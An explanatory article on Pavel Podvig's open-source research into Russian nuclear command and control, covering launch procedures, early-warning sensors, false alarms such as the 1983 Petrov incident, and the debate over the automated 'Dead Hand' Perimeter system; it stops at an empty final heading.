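# Pavel Podvig on Russian nuclear command and control, the "Dead Hand" and new technologies

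## Who is Pavel Podvig, and how can anyone outside study a secret command system?

Pavel Podvig is a Russian physicist and arms control researcher, based in Geneva, who uses open sources to study Soviet and Russian nuclear forces. Much of this work concerns nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communication links through which a country's leaders decide to use nuclear weapons and pass the order to the crews. The Russian state publishes almost nothing about these arrangements, so the value of Podvig's account depends heavily on its sources.

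Podvig graduated in physics from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1988 and taught there from 1990 to 2001. In August 1991, months before the Soviet Union dissolved, he joined the institute's Center for Arms Control Studies, which was the first independent organisation in Russia to work on the technical side of disarmament, according to *Pavel Podvig*, a biography from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. His curriculum vitae lists fellowships at MIT in the 1990s, research posts at Princeton from 2000 and at Stanford from 2004 to 2010, and a doctorate in political science, earned in Moscow in 2004. He joined the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) as a consultant in 2011 and became a senior researcher in January 2012. He still holds that post in 2026, in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, according to UNIDIR's staff page,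 *Pavel Podvig*.

Podvig's UNIDIR publications deal mostly with verifying disarmament and with fissile materials, the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into warheads. His research on launch orders is part of a separate project, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which he has run since 1995 and whose findings are his own, not the UN's.

The project's major early result was a reference book, *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which seven Russian researchers wrote with Podvig as editor. It came out in Moscow in 1998, and MIT Press published an English edition of almost 700 pages, with newer data, in 2001. The book covers the history of the strategic forces, the political and military leadership, nuclear planning, command and control, the warhead industry, missiles, submarines, bombers, early warning and every Soviet nuclear test. The data come from open, mainly Russian sources, according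 to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* page.

Publishing the book in Russia was risky. Reuters (1998) reported from the Moscow launch that two men had recently gone on trial for spying after publishing military details. None of the seven authors held a security clearance, and they spent about 18 months on checks, giving the manuscript to serving and former officers. One reader, the reserve major-general Vladimir Byelous, advised them to cut passages that could have got them into trouble. Podvig said that nobody had officially censored the book but that "we had to sacrifice something". The sensitive parts were mainly about force structure and military doctrine, the subjects in the book closest to command and control. The authors therefore probably knew a little more than they printed in the Russian edition.

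The checks did not satisfy the security services. Sokov (2002), in *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a review of the English edition, repeated the foreword's statement that the Federal Security Service (FSB) suspected the book of containing classified information. Eliot Cohen wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, as quoted on the *Reviews* page of Podvig's project, that the secret police confiscated the available Russian copies and the computer disks in 1999. That October the FSB arrested Igor Sutyagin, one of the book's seven authors, who later faced espionage charges.

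Specialists received the book well. Sokov called it "a veritable encyclopedia" and valued its independence, because many other Russian books of the 1990s were written by weapons designers who favoured their own firms' missiles. Sokov's only complaint was that the reference format left no room for the political intrigue behind the weapons decisions.

Podvig continues this work on his website, russianforces.org. Its blog publishes news of missile tests, notes on the composition of the Russian arsenal, and translations of Soviet documents. Since about late 2025, a Substack newsletter has carried much of the same material. *Launch of mobile Yars missile from Plesetsk* (Podvig, 2026) is a typical test report published in both places. The newsletter also includes opinion pieces, such as *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026), which grew out of a project on norms against such threats. Some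 blog posts are openly provisional. When Podvig (2021) translated a Soviet note on mobile missiles, he called his reading "just a first take on the document" and asked readers for corrections.

### The forces and the three ways to retaliate

The Soviet Union built its strategic arsenal around land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, and kept about 1,400 of them through the 1980s. Most stood in underground silos. An enemy knows where a silo is, so a silo missile survives an attack only if the silo can withstand a nearby nuclear explosion or the missile has already been launched. From the 1980s the country also put ICBMs on trucks and trains so that they would be harder to find. Normally only about a fifth of the mobile regiments were on patrol or at field positions, and the rest were on alert at their bases.

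The other two parts of the force are missile submarines and long-range bombers. The submarines went to sea with their warheads on board. Podvig (2025) points out in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the bombers have never flown patrols with nuclear weapons, which spared the Soviet Union the accidents such patrols can cause.

Early warning comes from satellites, which detect missiles shortly after launch, and from large ground radars, which pick them up later in flight. The Soviet radar network took shape in the 1970s. The satellites began limited operations in 1978 and entered full service in 1982. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its own territory, so its radars could confirm a satellite alarm only when little time remained.

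A country under missile attack can respond at three points, which differ in when its leadership gives the launch order. Podvig's argument about Russian procedure depends on distinguishing them.

| Option | Russian term | When the order goes out | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | *vstrechnyy udar* | After sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded | Sensors that leaders can trust, and a decision within minutes |
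| Launch under attack | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first explosions on the country's territory, while the attack continues | Very fast command links, and missiles that can fly through the effects of nearby explosions |
| Deep second strike | *otvetnyy udar* | After the whole attack has landed | Launchers and command links that survive it |

Only a few minutes may separate the first two options, but they fail in different ways. With launch on warning, a faulty computer or a misread radar track could be enough to start a nuclear war. With launch under attack, the leaders have proof that no software error can produce, but some of their missiles, and perhaps some of the leaders, are gone by the time they act.

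These definitions follow handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defence official, which Podvig published on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project website. The notes corrected the American-influenced wording of the 2001 book. Khromov described deep second strike as the primary Soviet option because it allowed more time to decide and was less technically demanding than launch under attack. Having both options made an attacker less sure of the result. English-language writers often translate *otvetno-vstrechnyy* as "launch on warning", which Podvig considers a mistake, so readers who meet the Russian term elsewhere may need to check which option the writer means.

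### Where the evidence comes from

In 2001 Podvig and his co-authors admitted, in a note to the book's second chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, that there was "almost no information about the Russian command and control system". They based their description on a few publications, chiefly by the American analyst Bruce Blair, with additions from the Russian specialist Valery Yarynich and the writer Steven Zaloga.

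The largest improvement since then came from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a rocket designer. In 1974 he moved from a missile complex in Ukraine to the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, where he advised the secretary for the defence industry until 1990. He kept handwritten technical journals and collected thousands of pages of documents. He deposited half of them at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. The journalist David Hoffman arranged for the other half to leave Russia, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009).

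The archive is most useful on hardware. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used it to test the American fear in the late 1970s that Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all American ICBMs in their silos. US intelligence estimated that half of the warheads on the upgraded Soviet missiles of that time would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Flight-test results in Kataev's papers put that distance at about 400 metres.

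The difference matters because of how silos fail. In the 2001 book, Podvig and his colleagues gave a rule for the distance *R*, in kilometres, within which a warhead of *q* megatons destroys its target:

*R* = *k* × *q*^(1/3)

For a silo built to withstand 100 atmospheres of pressure, *k* is 0.4, so a half-megaton warhead, the size the upgraded missiles carried, must land within about 320 metres. At the accuracy US intelligence assumed, more than half of the warheads would land that close. At an accuracy of 400 metres, most would miss. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American analysts had estimated ten years earlier. He notes that the test data are flawed because the missiles flew about 6,300 kilometres in the tests, while American bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away.

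Kataev's papers are a weaker guide to what Soviet leaders intended. Podvig uses them to argue that the Soviet Union was preparing to retaliate and had no plan for a disarming first strike. He points out that the country spent heavily on helping missiles survive an attack and dropped a guided warhead that would have made them much more accurate. He also relies on the absence of any first-strike plan from the documents. But Hoffman, who knew the collection well, warned that the papers "aren't comprehensive or systematic" and that some are fragments or drafts, so the absence of a plan is weaker evidence than a test result.

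In 2021 Podvig translated an undated Soviet note on mobile missiles, which he guesses was written around 1990, possibly in 1988. He could not find it in the archive's guide, but he counts it among "the very few documents" that give a glimpse of Soviet thinking on nuclear strategy. The note assigns mobile missiles 90 percent of the Rocket Forces' tasks in a deep second strike, and silo missiles about 70 percent of the targets in a launch under attack. Mobile missiles that survived an attack were expected to hit up to 80 targets in the United States. Podvig writes that this figure probably assumes one surviving train with three ten-warhead missiles, plus about 50 single-warhead missiles on trucks.

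He also takes the drafters' omission of launch on warning as support for the view that it was not part of Soviet planning. That may be right, but the drafters were arguing for keeping mobile missiles, which are meant to survive an attack, so they had little reason to discuss firing before one arrived.

For the launch procedure, Podvig relies on Yarynich's 2003 book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*. Yarynich had been an officer in the Strategic Rocket Forces with access to secret information, according to a review on the blog Fuldapocalypse Fiction, and wrote the book to make command and control "a subject of public discussion", according to a library catalogue entry. Podvig's 2025 paper cites it for the authorisation codes, the conference call among the leaders and the conditions under which a reserve command post may act. An insider can describe these steps as no outsider could,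 but readers have to take the insider's word for them. Terminology also varies between the two accounts. What Podvig calls the preliminary command, an order that makes a launch physically possible without launching anything, combines two steps that are separate in Yarynich's account. Agreement between Yarynich and the 2001 book is not independent confirmation, because that book had already drawn on Yarynich's earlier articles.

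Podvig's most personal source is Khromov, who worked from 1966 to 1990 for the Military Industrial Commission, the body that oversaw Soviet weapons programmes. The two talked over several years before Khromov died in 2007. "He wouldn't give me all answers," Podvig recalls, because he "knew the limits of secrecy very well". Podvig trusts what Khromov did tell him, and says he remembers nothing in the Kataev documents that contradicts it. That comparison is a useful check where the two sources overlap, as they do on missile programmes. It helps less with claims for which Podvig cites only Khromov, such as the story that designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

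Podvig holds other people's interviews to a stricter standard. Soviet officers who spoke to American researchers after the Cold War strongly supported his view that Moscow did not seek a first-strike capability, but he wrote in 2008 that such testimony needs corroboration, including from documents, to be convincing. By that standard, the account of Soviet missiles is well supported, more so than the account of who does what in the minutes before a launch.

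Accidents and false alarms are the least documented part of the subject. In the 2025 paper, Podvig calls the documentary evidence about them "virtually nonexistent" and relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He still has "a fairly high level of confidence" that the most serious incidents are known, but it is hard to see how anyone could test that. The semi-official history of the directorate that guards Russian warheads, for instance, mentions no accident with shorter-range weapons, and Podvig acknowledges that some incidents may have gone unreported.

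Nearly all of this evidence describes a system that Soviet engineers designed decades ago. Podvig says "we don't really know" whether Russia has a launch-on-warning option today. He expects the basic principles to be the same, mainly because better radars and satellites have not changed the geography that leaves Russian leaders so little time.

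## How is a Russian launch order given, and could a false alarm trigger one?

The launch procedure that Podvig describes in his February 2025 working paper is the Soviet one, which he thinks Russia has kept in its essentials. In peacetime the missile forces cannot carry out a launch order, even a genuine one, because the system that would transmit it is not in a working state. The leaders have to change that with the preliminary command, and they decide on the launch itself later. From the first alarm, the steps are:

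1. Satellites or radars pick up what looks like a missile launch, and the early-warning system classifies it, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch".
2. Officers at the command post of the early-warning army, and possibly at that of the air defence forces, judge whether the alarm is real before it goes to the General Staff. Computers may send the gravest alarms up the chain at once, with the officers' judgement following.
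3. The duty officer at the General Staff's command post checks the alarm and opens a conference call with the political and military leaders.
4. If the leaders agree to act, they send the preliminary command.
5. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
6. The leaders decide whether to order a launch. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, go unanswered, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

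The conference call runs over Kavkaz, a secure communications network. Podvig believes it has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each of the three has a Cheget, the portable terminal that journalists call the nuclear briefcase. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), Ryabikhin, an arms control researcher who served in the Soviet Air Force, writes that the Cheget is part of Kazbek, the automated command system of the strategic forces. He adds that the forces accept permission to use nuclear weapons only when the code arrives from at least two terminals. He gives no source for this rule and doesn't say whether one of the two has to be the president's.

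Soviet designers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision, and Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary of the Communist Party could not order a launch alone. The 2001 book's chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a further safeguard against a leader who wanted to strike first: the system would not accept a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system. If no attack was under way, officers at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, and they would need orders from both the leader and the defence minister to do so.

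Podvig thinks leaders would not find the preliminary command prohibitively hard to send, because it does not itself launch anything. Sending it is still a serious step, since it also allows a reserve command post to act, under certain conditions, if the leaders are dead. From then on, the main safeguard against a launch on a false alarm is the rule about waiting for explosions.

### How Podvig came to this view

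That rule is missing from Podvig's early work. *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994) treated launch on warning as a significant part of Soviet strategy. It dated the capability to 1982, when the military connected its satellites to the command system. The 2001 chapter described launch on warning as the main Soviet option. In that account, the leader could order a launch once satellites had detected enemy missiles and radars had confirmed them. Only a command post acting without the leader needed evidence of explosions.

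Within two years Podvig had changed his mind. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), he wrote that the Soviet Union "never considered launch-on-warning as its primary war option". He based this on what the radars and satellites could and could not detect.

The change was not complete, however. In a short 2005 article, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Podvig still counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had implemented launch on warning, though he thought its officers never trusted the sensors enough to launch on their data alone. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), he accepted that Russia seemed able to launch on warning in a crisis, and called this "most certainly the primary mission" of the early-warning system.

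A firm statement of this rule appeared in 2019, when Podvig published Khromov's notes. Khromov had written that the order for a launch under attack could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Podvig's 2025 paper cites Yarynich's book for the same point. The evidence for the rule is therefore the word of two insiders, and Podvig's earlier technical argument makes it plausible.

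In the late 1960s, Soviet missile designers fought over which missiles to build, a dispute known as the "small civil war". The government set up a commission to settle it, which recommended deep second strike. Officials considered launch on warning at the time and rejected it. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began to prepare for launch under attack, partly by hardening its missiles so that they could take off after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

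### What the radars and satellites can see

An American land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to reach Russia. Satellites can report it almost at once, but their reports are sometimes wrong. Analysts therefore usually assume that leaders would want confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, in practice radar. The curve of the Earth hides a missile from a distant radar until late in its flight.

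In the 2006 article, Podvig compared how early the two countries could confirm an attack. The United States has forward radars in places such as Greenland and Britain, and in most scenarios it would have confirmation from both kinds of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia, which has no such radars, might not detect an American attack until about 20 minutes before impact, and confirmation might come 15 to 17 minutes before, or only 10. American submarines can also fire from close to Russia, with flight times of 15 minutes or less. Satellites can give an earlier first alarm, but they do little to speed up confirmation.

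The leaders would have to join the call, agree, and get an order to the crews in the minutes left. Soviet planners dealt with this by assuming that a crisis would precede a nuclear war and give them hours or days to disperse the mobile missiles and move leaders into bunkers.

This is a good argument against relying on launch on warning in peacetime, but it does not rule out that leaders would try it. Podvig wrote in the same article that nothing would prevent Russia from trying, and a leadership that had already moved to its bunkers would lose less time.

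The Soviet satellites had limits of their own. They looked at the Earth at a grazing angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space and not against sunlit clouds. For that to work, the satellite has to be low in the sky as seen from the missile. Podvig gave the largest workable angle, *α*, as:

cos *α* = (*R* + *h*₁) / (*R* + *h*₂)

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres, *h*₁ is the height of the cloud tops, about 10 kilometres, and *h*₂ is the height at which the missile's engines burn out. With burnout at 200 kilometres, *α* is about 14 degrees. A satellite on the Soviet orbits met this condition for only part of each day, so continuous coverage of the American missile fields required nine satellites. They could not detect launches from submarines, and a low sun could blind their detectors.

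Radar coverage also had gaps, and the collapse of the Soviet Union left most of the radars outside Russia. In May 2001 a fire at a control centre near Moscow cut contact with all four working satellites, and Russia had no warning from space for almost four months. Podvig concluded in 2003 that it was "safe to assume that Russia will never have a radar network" capable of early warning.

He was wrong about that. Russia built new Voronezh radars, which crews can assemble quickly from prefabricated parts, and according to headlines in his site's *Blog archive*, three more would close the remaining gaps in 2017. The old satellites had all failed by early 2015, and that November Russia launched the first Tundra, a new type of satellite that can apparently detect missiles against the background of the Earth.

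How many Tundra satellites still work is unclear. In *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), Podvig reported that there might be only one, because the others had stopped making regular orbit corrections. Days later he partly took this back in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). Other satellite watchers had told him that four of the satellites were shifting their orbits together, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and that radio signals seemed normal. His site's *Early warning* page lists those four as possibly operational, but reliable detection would probably require ten.

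The war against Ukraine has damaged the radar network too. Ukrainian drones struck the site at Armavir in southern Russia on 23 May 2024 and apparently damaged both of its radars. When Podvig published *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* in August 2026, he did not know whether they were working again. The radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked on 26 May 2024, but it is unclear whether it was damaged. According to the 2001 chapter, Russian doctrine allowed leaders to consider a nuclear first strike if key parts of the early-warning system were attacked. Russia did not respond to the 2024 attacks with nuclear weapons.

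Podvig does not think that losing satellites is necessarily a cause for concern. Officers who distrust their sensors are less likely to act on a false alarm, and he argued in 2006 that repairing the system could increase the danger by making them trust it more. For the same reason, he worried that American operators might trust their better system too much. But Russia's leaders need some warning even under the procedure he describes, because the preliminary command has to go out before the first warheads reach Moscow. If they feared that they would not detect an attack in time, they might send that command early in a crisis, which the 2001 chapter says they can do without any alarm.

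### The alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the early-warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it reported several more and raised the warning to "missile attack". The duty officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see a missile, and Petrov reported to the early-warning army that the alarm was false.

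Petrov later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, that the Americans would not start a war with only a few missiles, and that the satellite system was new and known to give false alarms. The ground radars had also detected nothing, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. A military commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

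Under the procedure in Podvig's paper, the computer's alarm apparently went automatically up the chain as far as the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. There is no evidence that anyone at the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. If they had believed it, they would have called the leaders, who could have sent the preliminary command. Everyone would then have waited for explosions. The supposed missiles would have been due about half an hour after launch, and when nothing exploded, the leaders would have had no grounds to order a launch. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button", though he also praised Petrov's "courage and guts".

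Under launch on warning, the leaders would have had to decide before the half hour was up. For the first 10 to 15 minutes or more, they would have had only the satellite alarm and Petrov's assurance that it was false. After that, the radars should have detected any real warheads, and they would have found none. Leaders who insisted on radar confirmation, as the 2001 chapter said the system required, would still not have launched. A mistaken war would have needed a second failure, such as a radar error at the same time or a decision to trust the satellites alone. Petrov's call would have mattered far more in that situation, because the leaders would have had so little other evidence that the computer was wrong.

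Some Russians dismiss the incident. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) calls it "an ordinary routine moment" and quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, as saying that the satellites were still being tested and not yet connected to the command system. His account is hard to reconcile with Podvig's evidence that the system entered service in December 1982 and that the alarm reached the General Staff. The military also took the alarm seriously enough to have the commission report to the defence minister.

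Bruce Blair, the American analyst whose work Podvig and his co-authors had drawn on for the 2001 book, disagreed. He believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack in 1983. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in the Politburo, the military and the intelligence services feared a Western first strike in 1983, to varying degrees. Yuri Andropov, who was the Soviet leader by September 1983, had told KGB officers in 1981, when he headed the agency, that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack.

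The disagreement is about whether frightened leaders would have kept to the rule. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed launch on warning, so once leaders had sent the preliminary command, they could have ordered a launch without waiting for explosions. His sources describe the procedure, but nobody can know what Andropov would have done with ten minutes left. Even so, the outcome Blair describes would have required several things to go wrong after Petrov's call. The alarm also involved only a few missiles, and the Soviet Union could still have retaliated after being hit by them.

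In the future, an officer in Petrov's position might have less information for judging a warning. Ryabikhin writes that the designers later removed the channel operators used to judge the satellite pictures, because they trusted the algorithm more than an officer under stress. Operators could still send a separate message to argue that a warning was false.

### Other false alarms

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget to talk to the military leadership. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the launch. Citing a 2014 message from Blair, he says officials may have demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin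 the day after the launch. Nobody has reported that the leaders sent the preliminary command.

The alarm of 13 January 1978 is less famous but in one way more worrying, because it came from a radar site, and radar is supposed to be a check on false satellite warnings. A senior party official was visiting the site, in the Far East, and the commander wanted to show him how the system worked. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command post, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled it only about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system made a similar error when it treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as real. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure.

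Podvig cites another case from Yarynich, in which a technical fault in the mid-1970s sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Only one, at division level, obeyed, while the rest recognised the mistake and ignored the order. The order could not have launched any missiles, and it is reassuring that so many officers used their judgement, but it is worrying that one centre acted on a false order and that the others ignored an order that could have been real.

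### Would Russia launch on warning today?

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, thinks a false alarm might trigger a launch. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), he wrote that both Russia and the United States still planned for launch on warning in response to a massive attack. By his account, Russian leaders would wait for radars to establish the scale of the attack and where the warheads were heading, and could then order a launch before any warhead exploded. He thought a sensible leader would not launch over one missile or a few, but he did not trust anyone's judgement in a crisis with minutes to decide. He wanted the two presidents to give up launch on warning.

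Dvorkin explicitly describes a decision made before impact, so Podvig's complaint about mistranslated terms does not refute him. The loss of the satellites does not refute him either, because he knew about it when he wrote. If radar data are enough for the decision, the disagreement is about whether 10 or 15 minutes is enough time.

Russian policy has since moved towards Dvorkin's description. In 2020 Russia listed "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against it or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. In 2024 it added data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which also covers aircraft and cruise missiles. Neither clause requires the attack to be nuclear.

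Podvig accepts that these clauses clearly allow launch on warning and that Russia is technically capable of it. He thinks they may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the outcome, and he sees no proof that launch on warning has become the preferred option. The geography that led Soviet planners to favour waiting has not changed.

Some of the equipment has changed, though. Ryabikhin reports that a new command centre replaced the General Staff's old one in December 2014, and that a newer version of the automated command system was designed to send orders directly to individual launchers. That could save time in transmitting an order, but it would not make the warning come sooner. Podvig does not know how far the 2020 and 2024 clauses have changed the actual procedure, and no public document settles the question.

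## Can a machine order a Russian nuclear strike?

The procedure described so far requires leaders to survive the first explosions, so an attacker might try to kill them at the outset in a "decapitating strike". Soviet designers prepared for this by giving a reserve command post the power to order retaliation and by building Perimeter, a backup system whose command rockets broadcast launch orders when other links have failed. Western writers often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would order a nuclear strike by itself. Podvig has disputed that description for twenty years, though his own account of the system has changed in that time.

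*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives three conditions that must be met before the reserve post can issue a launch order using its own codes. The leader must have authorised the post in advance, probably when sending the preliminary command. The command system's own equipment must confirm that contact with the leader has been lost. A network of detectors, which apparently respond to seismic waves and other effects of nuclear explosions, must register explosions on the country's territory. In the 2025 paper, Podvig adds that the central command post of the General Staff must also be out of action.

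The order still has to reach the missiles, and an attacker would probably have destroyed many of the cables and radio stations by then. Perimeter's command rockets carry communications equipment instead of a warhead. Once launched, they transmit the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Surviving silo missiles can then launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too.

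According to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985. Its first command rocket was based on a silo missile. Mobile versions called Gorn and Sirena followed, and the military planned to receive a newer one, Sirena-M, by 2025.

Much of what happens after the launch order is therefore automatic, which helps explain the system's reputation. Bruce Blair, who first revealed Perimeter publicly, wrote that its rockets could launch almost the entire missile force without human intervention. When a reader of Podvig's website quoted this, Podvig replied that Blair was mixing up different problems. A missile could leave its silo without any action by its crew, but somebody still had to decide to send the order. Khodorkovsky reports that Yarynich, Blair's source, later also clarified that people in a protected command post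 made the final decision.

Soviet designers also considered automating the decision. In the original plan, the leader could switch Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set time. This could help in a false alarm because a leader who was unsure of the warning could activate the system and cancel later, instead of having to choose immediately between launching and risking death before giving the order. But the planners worried that they might be unable to stop the sequence once it started. According to the 2001 chapter, by all indications they never deployed that version, and the command rockets fly only on a human order from the central command post or a reserve one.

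### The 1985 proposal

The idea of an automatic decision came up again in 1985. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's defence industry department, wrote an internal memorandum on how to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The top command would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary".

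Podvig published the document in 2006 and compared it to Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone. Belyakov evidently understood that a secret machine cannot deter anyone. Podvig presumes that the notification was meant to discourage a decapitating strike. Killing the leaders would gain an attacker little if retaliation no longer depended on them.

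The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz made a broader version of this argument in August 2026, writing that automation can make nuclear threats more credible. An adversary will always have some doubt about a threat to retaliate if a person could decide at the last moment not to carry it out. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up that option, and an adversary who knows this has more reason to back down.

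A system that nobody can call off is more frightening to an adversary, but it is also more dangerous when the alarm is false, which is what had worried Perimeter's designers. The adversary would also have to believe the announcement. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain its retaliation procedures to Washington, and he thinks an explanation might not have worked. The Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. A claim to have built a doomsday machine might be easier to believe, because it is a threat rather than a reassurance, but there would be no safe way to demonstrate it.

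### How Podvig's account has changed

The 2001 chapter stated confidently that Perimeter itself did not decide anything, but it did not entirely rule out a machine making the decision. It suggested that the "guaranteed launch feature" might have been one of the functions reserved for a superhardened command post that the Soviet Union had begun building under Yamantau, a mountain in the Urals.

In 2006 Podvig stated categorically that the Soviet Union had never built the automatic machine Belyakov wanted. Perimeter, he wrote, "did not and does not have" an automatic response, as quoted in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

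Podvig is more careful in the 2025 paper. He says nobody outside the system knows how much autonomy the reserve post's crew would have. He still concludes that the system never operated in the automatic mode, and that somebody in the chain of command would have to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

Podvig (2026) writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that the system could already run automatically in the 1980s, but the military did not use this capability at the time.

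A system that could run automatically but never did would fit both of the last two accounts. It is harder to reconcile with the 2006 account, in which Belyakov was asking officials to create an automatic system. That would be an odd request if they already had one, unless the existing equipment needed only a change of settings. Podvig gives no source in the 2026 post for the claim about the 1980s. A memorandum from 1985 also cannot show what happened after that year, so it cannot prove that the system has "never" operated automatically.

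Podvig has also changed what he means by the "Dead Hand". In 2006 he meant the automatic machine that nobody built. In 2026 he means the whole Soviet approach of preparing reserve posts to retaliate if the leaders are dead, with Perimeter as one of several ways to deliver the order. His claim that the Dead Hand never went away holds only in this second sense.

### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

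Podvig wrote the 2026 post in reply to a joint investigation by *The Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded. The investigation concerned Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals.

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes how reporters spent months in 2024 copying more than two million military procurement documents from a public Russian database. Thousands of the orders in these documents were for Object 1335. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The Insider adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. It also reports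 that the purchases included filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. In 2020 alone, contractors installed 5,429 light fixtures and 160 ventilation units.

This is good evidence that Russia has greatly expanded the bunker. But orders for steel and ventilation cannot show whether a person would decide on a launch, or who that would be. On that question, the investigators relied on articles by Russian officers, which The Insider summarises. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system at the site on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it was technically capable of "an automatic retaliatory strike".

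According to Khodorkovsky, Khalin had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. Khalin wrote in one article that Russia's leaders could now retaliate in both an "automated" and an "automatic" mode. Khodorkovsky explains that in the automated mode a person makes the final decision and can hesitate or check the information again. In the automatic mode, he says, the leaders switch the system on, and it retaliates without a further decision if the programmed conditions are met.

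Khalin is well placed to know what the equipment can do, but he is praising a project he led, in a newspaper for missile veterans. He describes a capability, which doesn't show whether Russia's leaders have ever chosen the automatic mode or plan to. If they had adopted Belyakov's scheme, they would have had a strong reason to announce it.

Podvig accepts that Russia has made a significant upgrade, but rejects the claim that it "reactivated" anything. His main evidence is a photograph, found by the Dossier Center, of a poster on the history of military unit 20003, which operates the bunker. According to the poster, in the late 1970s engineers proposed a command post with "absolute" protection. In 1981 they planned the site as a backup central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces, and found that radio waves pass unusually well through the rock, which matters for a post with deeply buried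 antennas. Construction began in 1982 and continues today.

Danwatch reports that military analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant, but at least one prominent analyst, Blair, had written that Kosvinsky restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate, because the older radio sites around Moscow had become vulnerable. The bunker's likely role also fits Podvig's description of Perimeter as a communication system. InternetUA's *Deep under the Urals they are hiding the "Dead Hand"* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Sunday Times* article, says that it could send long-wave radio signals to mobile launchers, whose rockets would then pass the coded order to the surviving silos.

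Experts also disagree about why Russia did the work. Jeffrey Lewis, an American nonproliferation specialist, thinks Russia is worried about growing US capabilities, according to Yesina (2026), *Russia has modernised the "Perimeter" nuclear retaliation system*, in the newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, links the work to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Those strikes can hardly explain orders placed in 2018, but they may be a reason to keep strengthening the site. Podvig sees no sign of "paranoia" and considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of having nuclear forces. He and Lewis could both be right, since a country builds such a bunker because it thinks somebody might be able to destroy its other ones.

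### Where automation is dangerous

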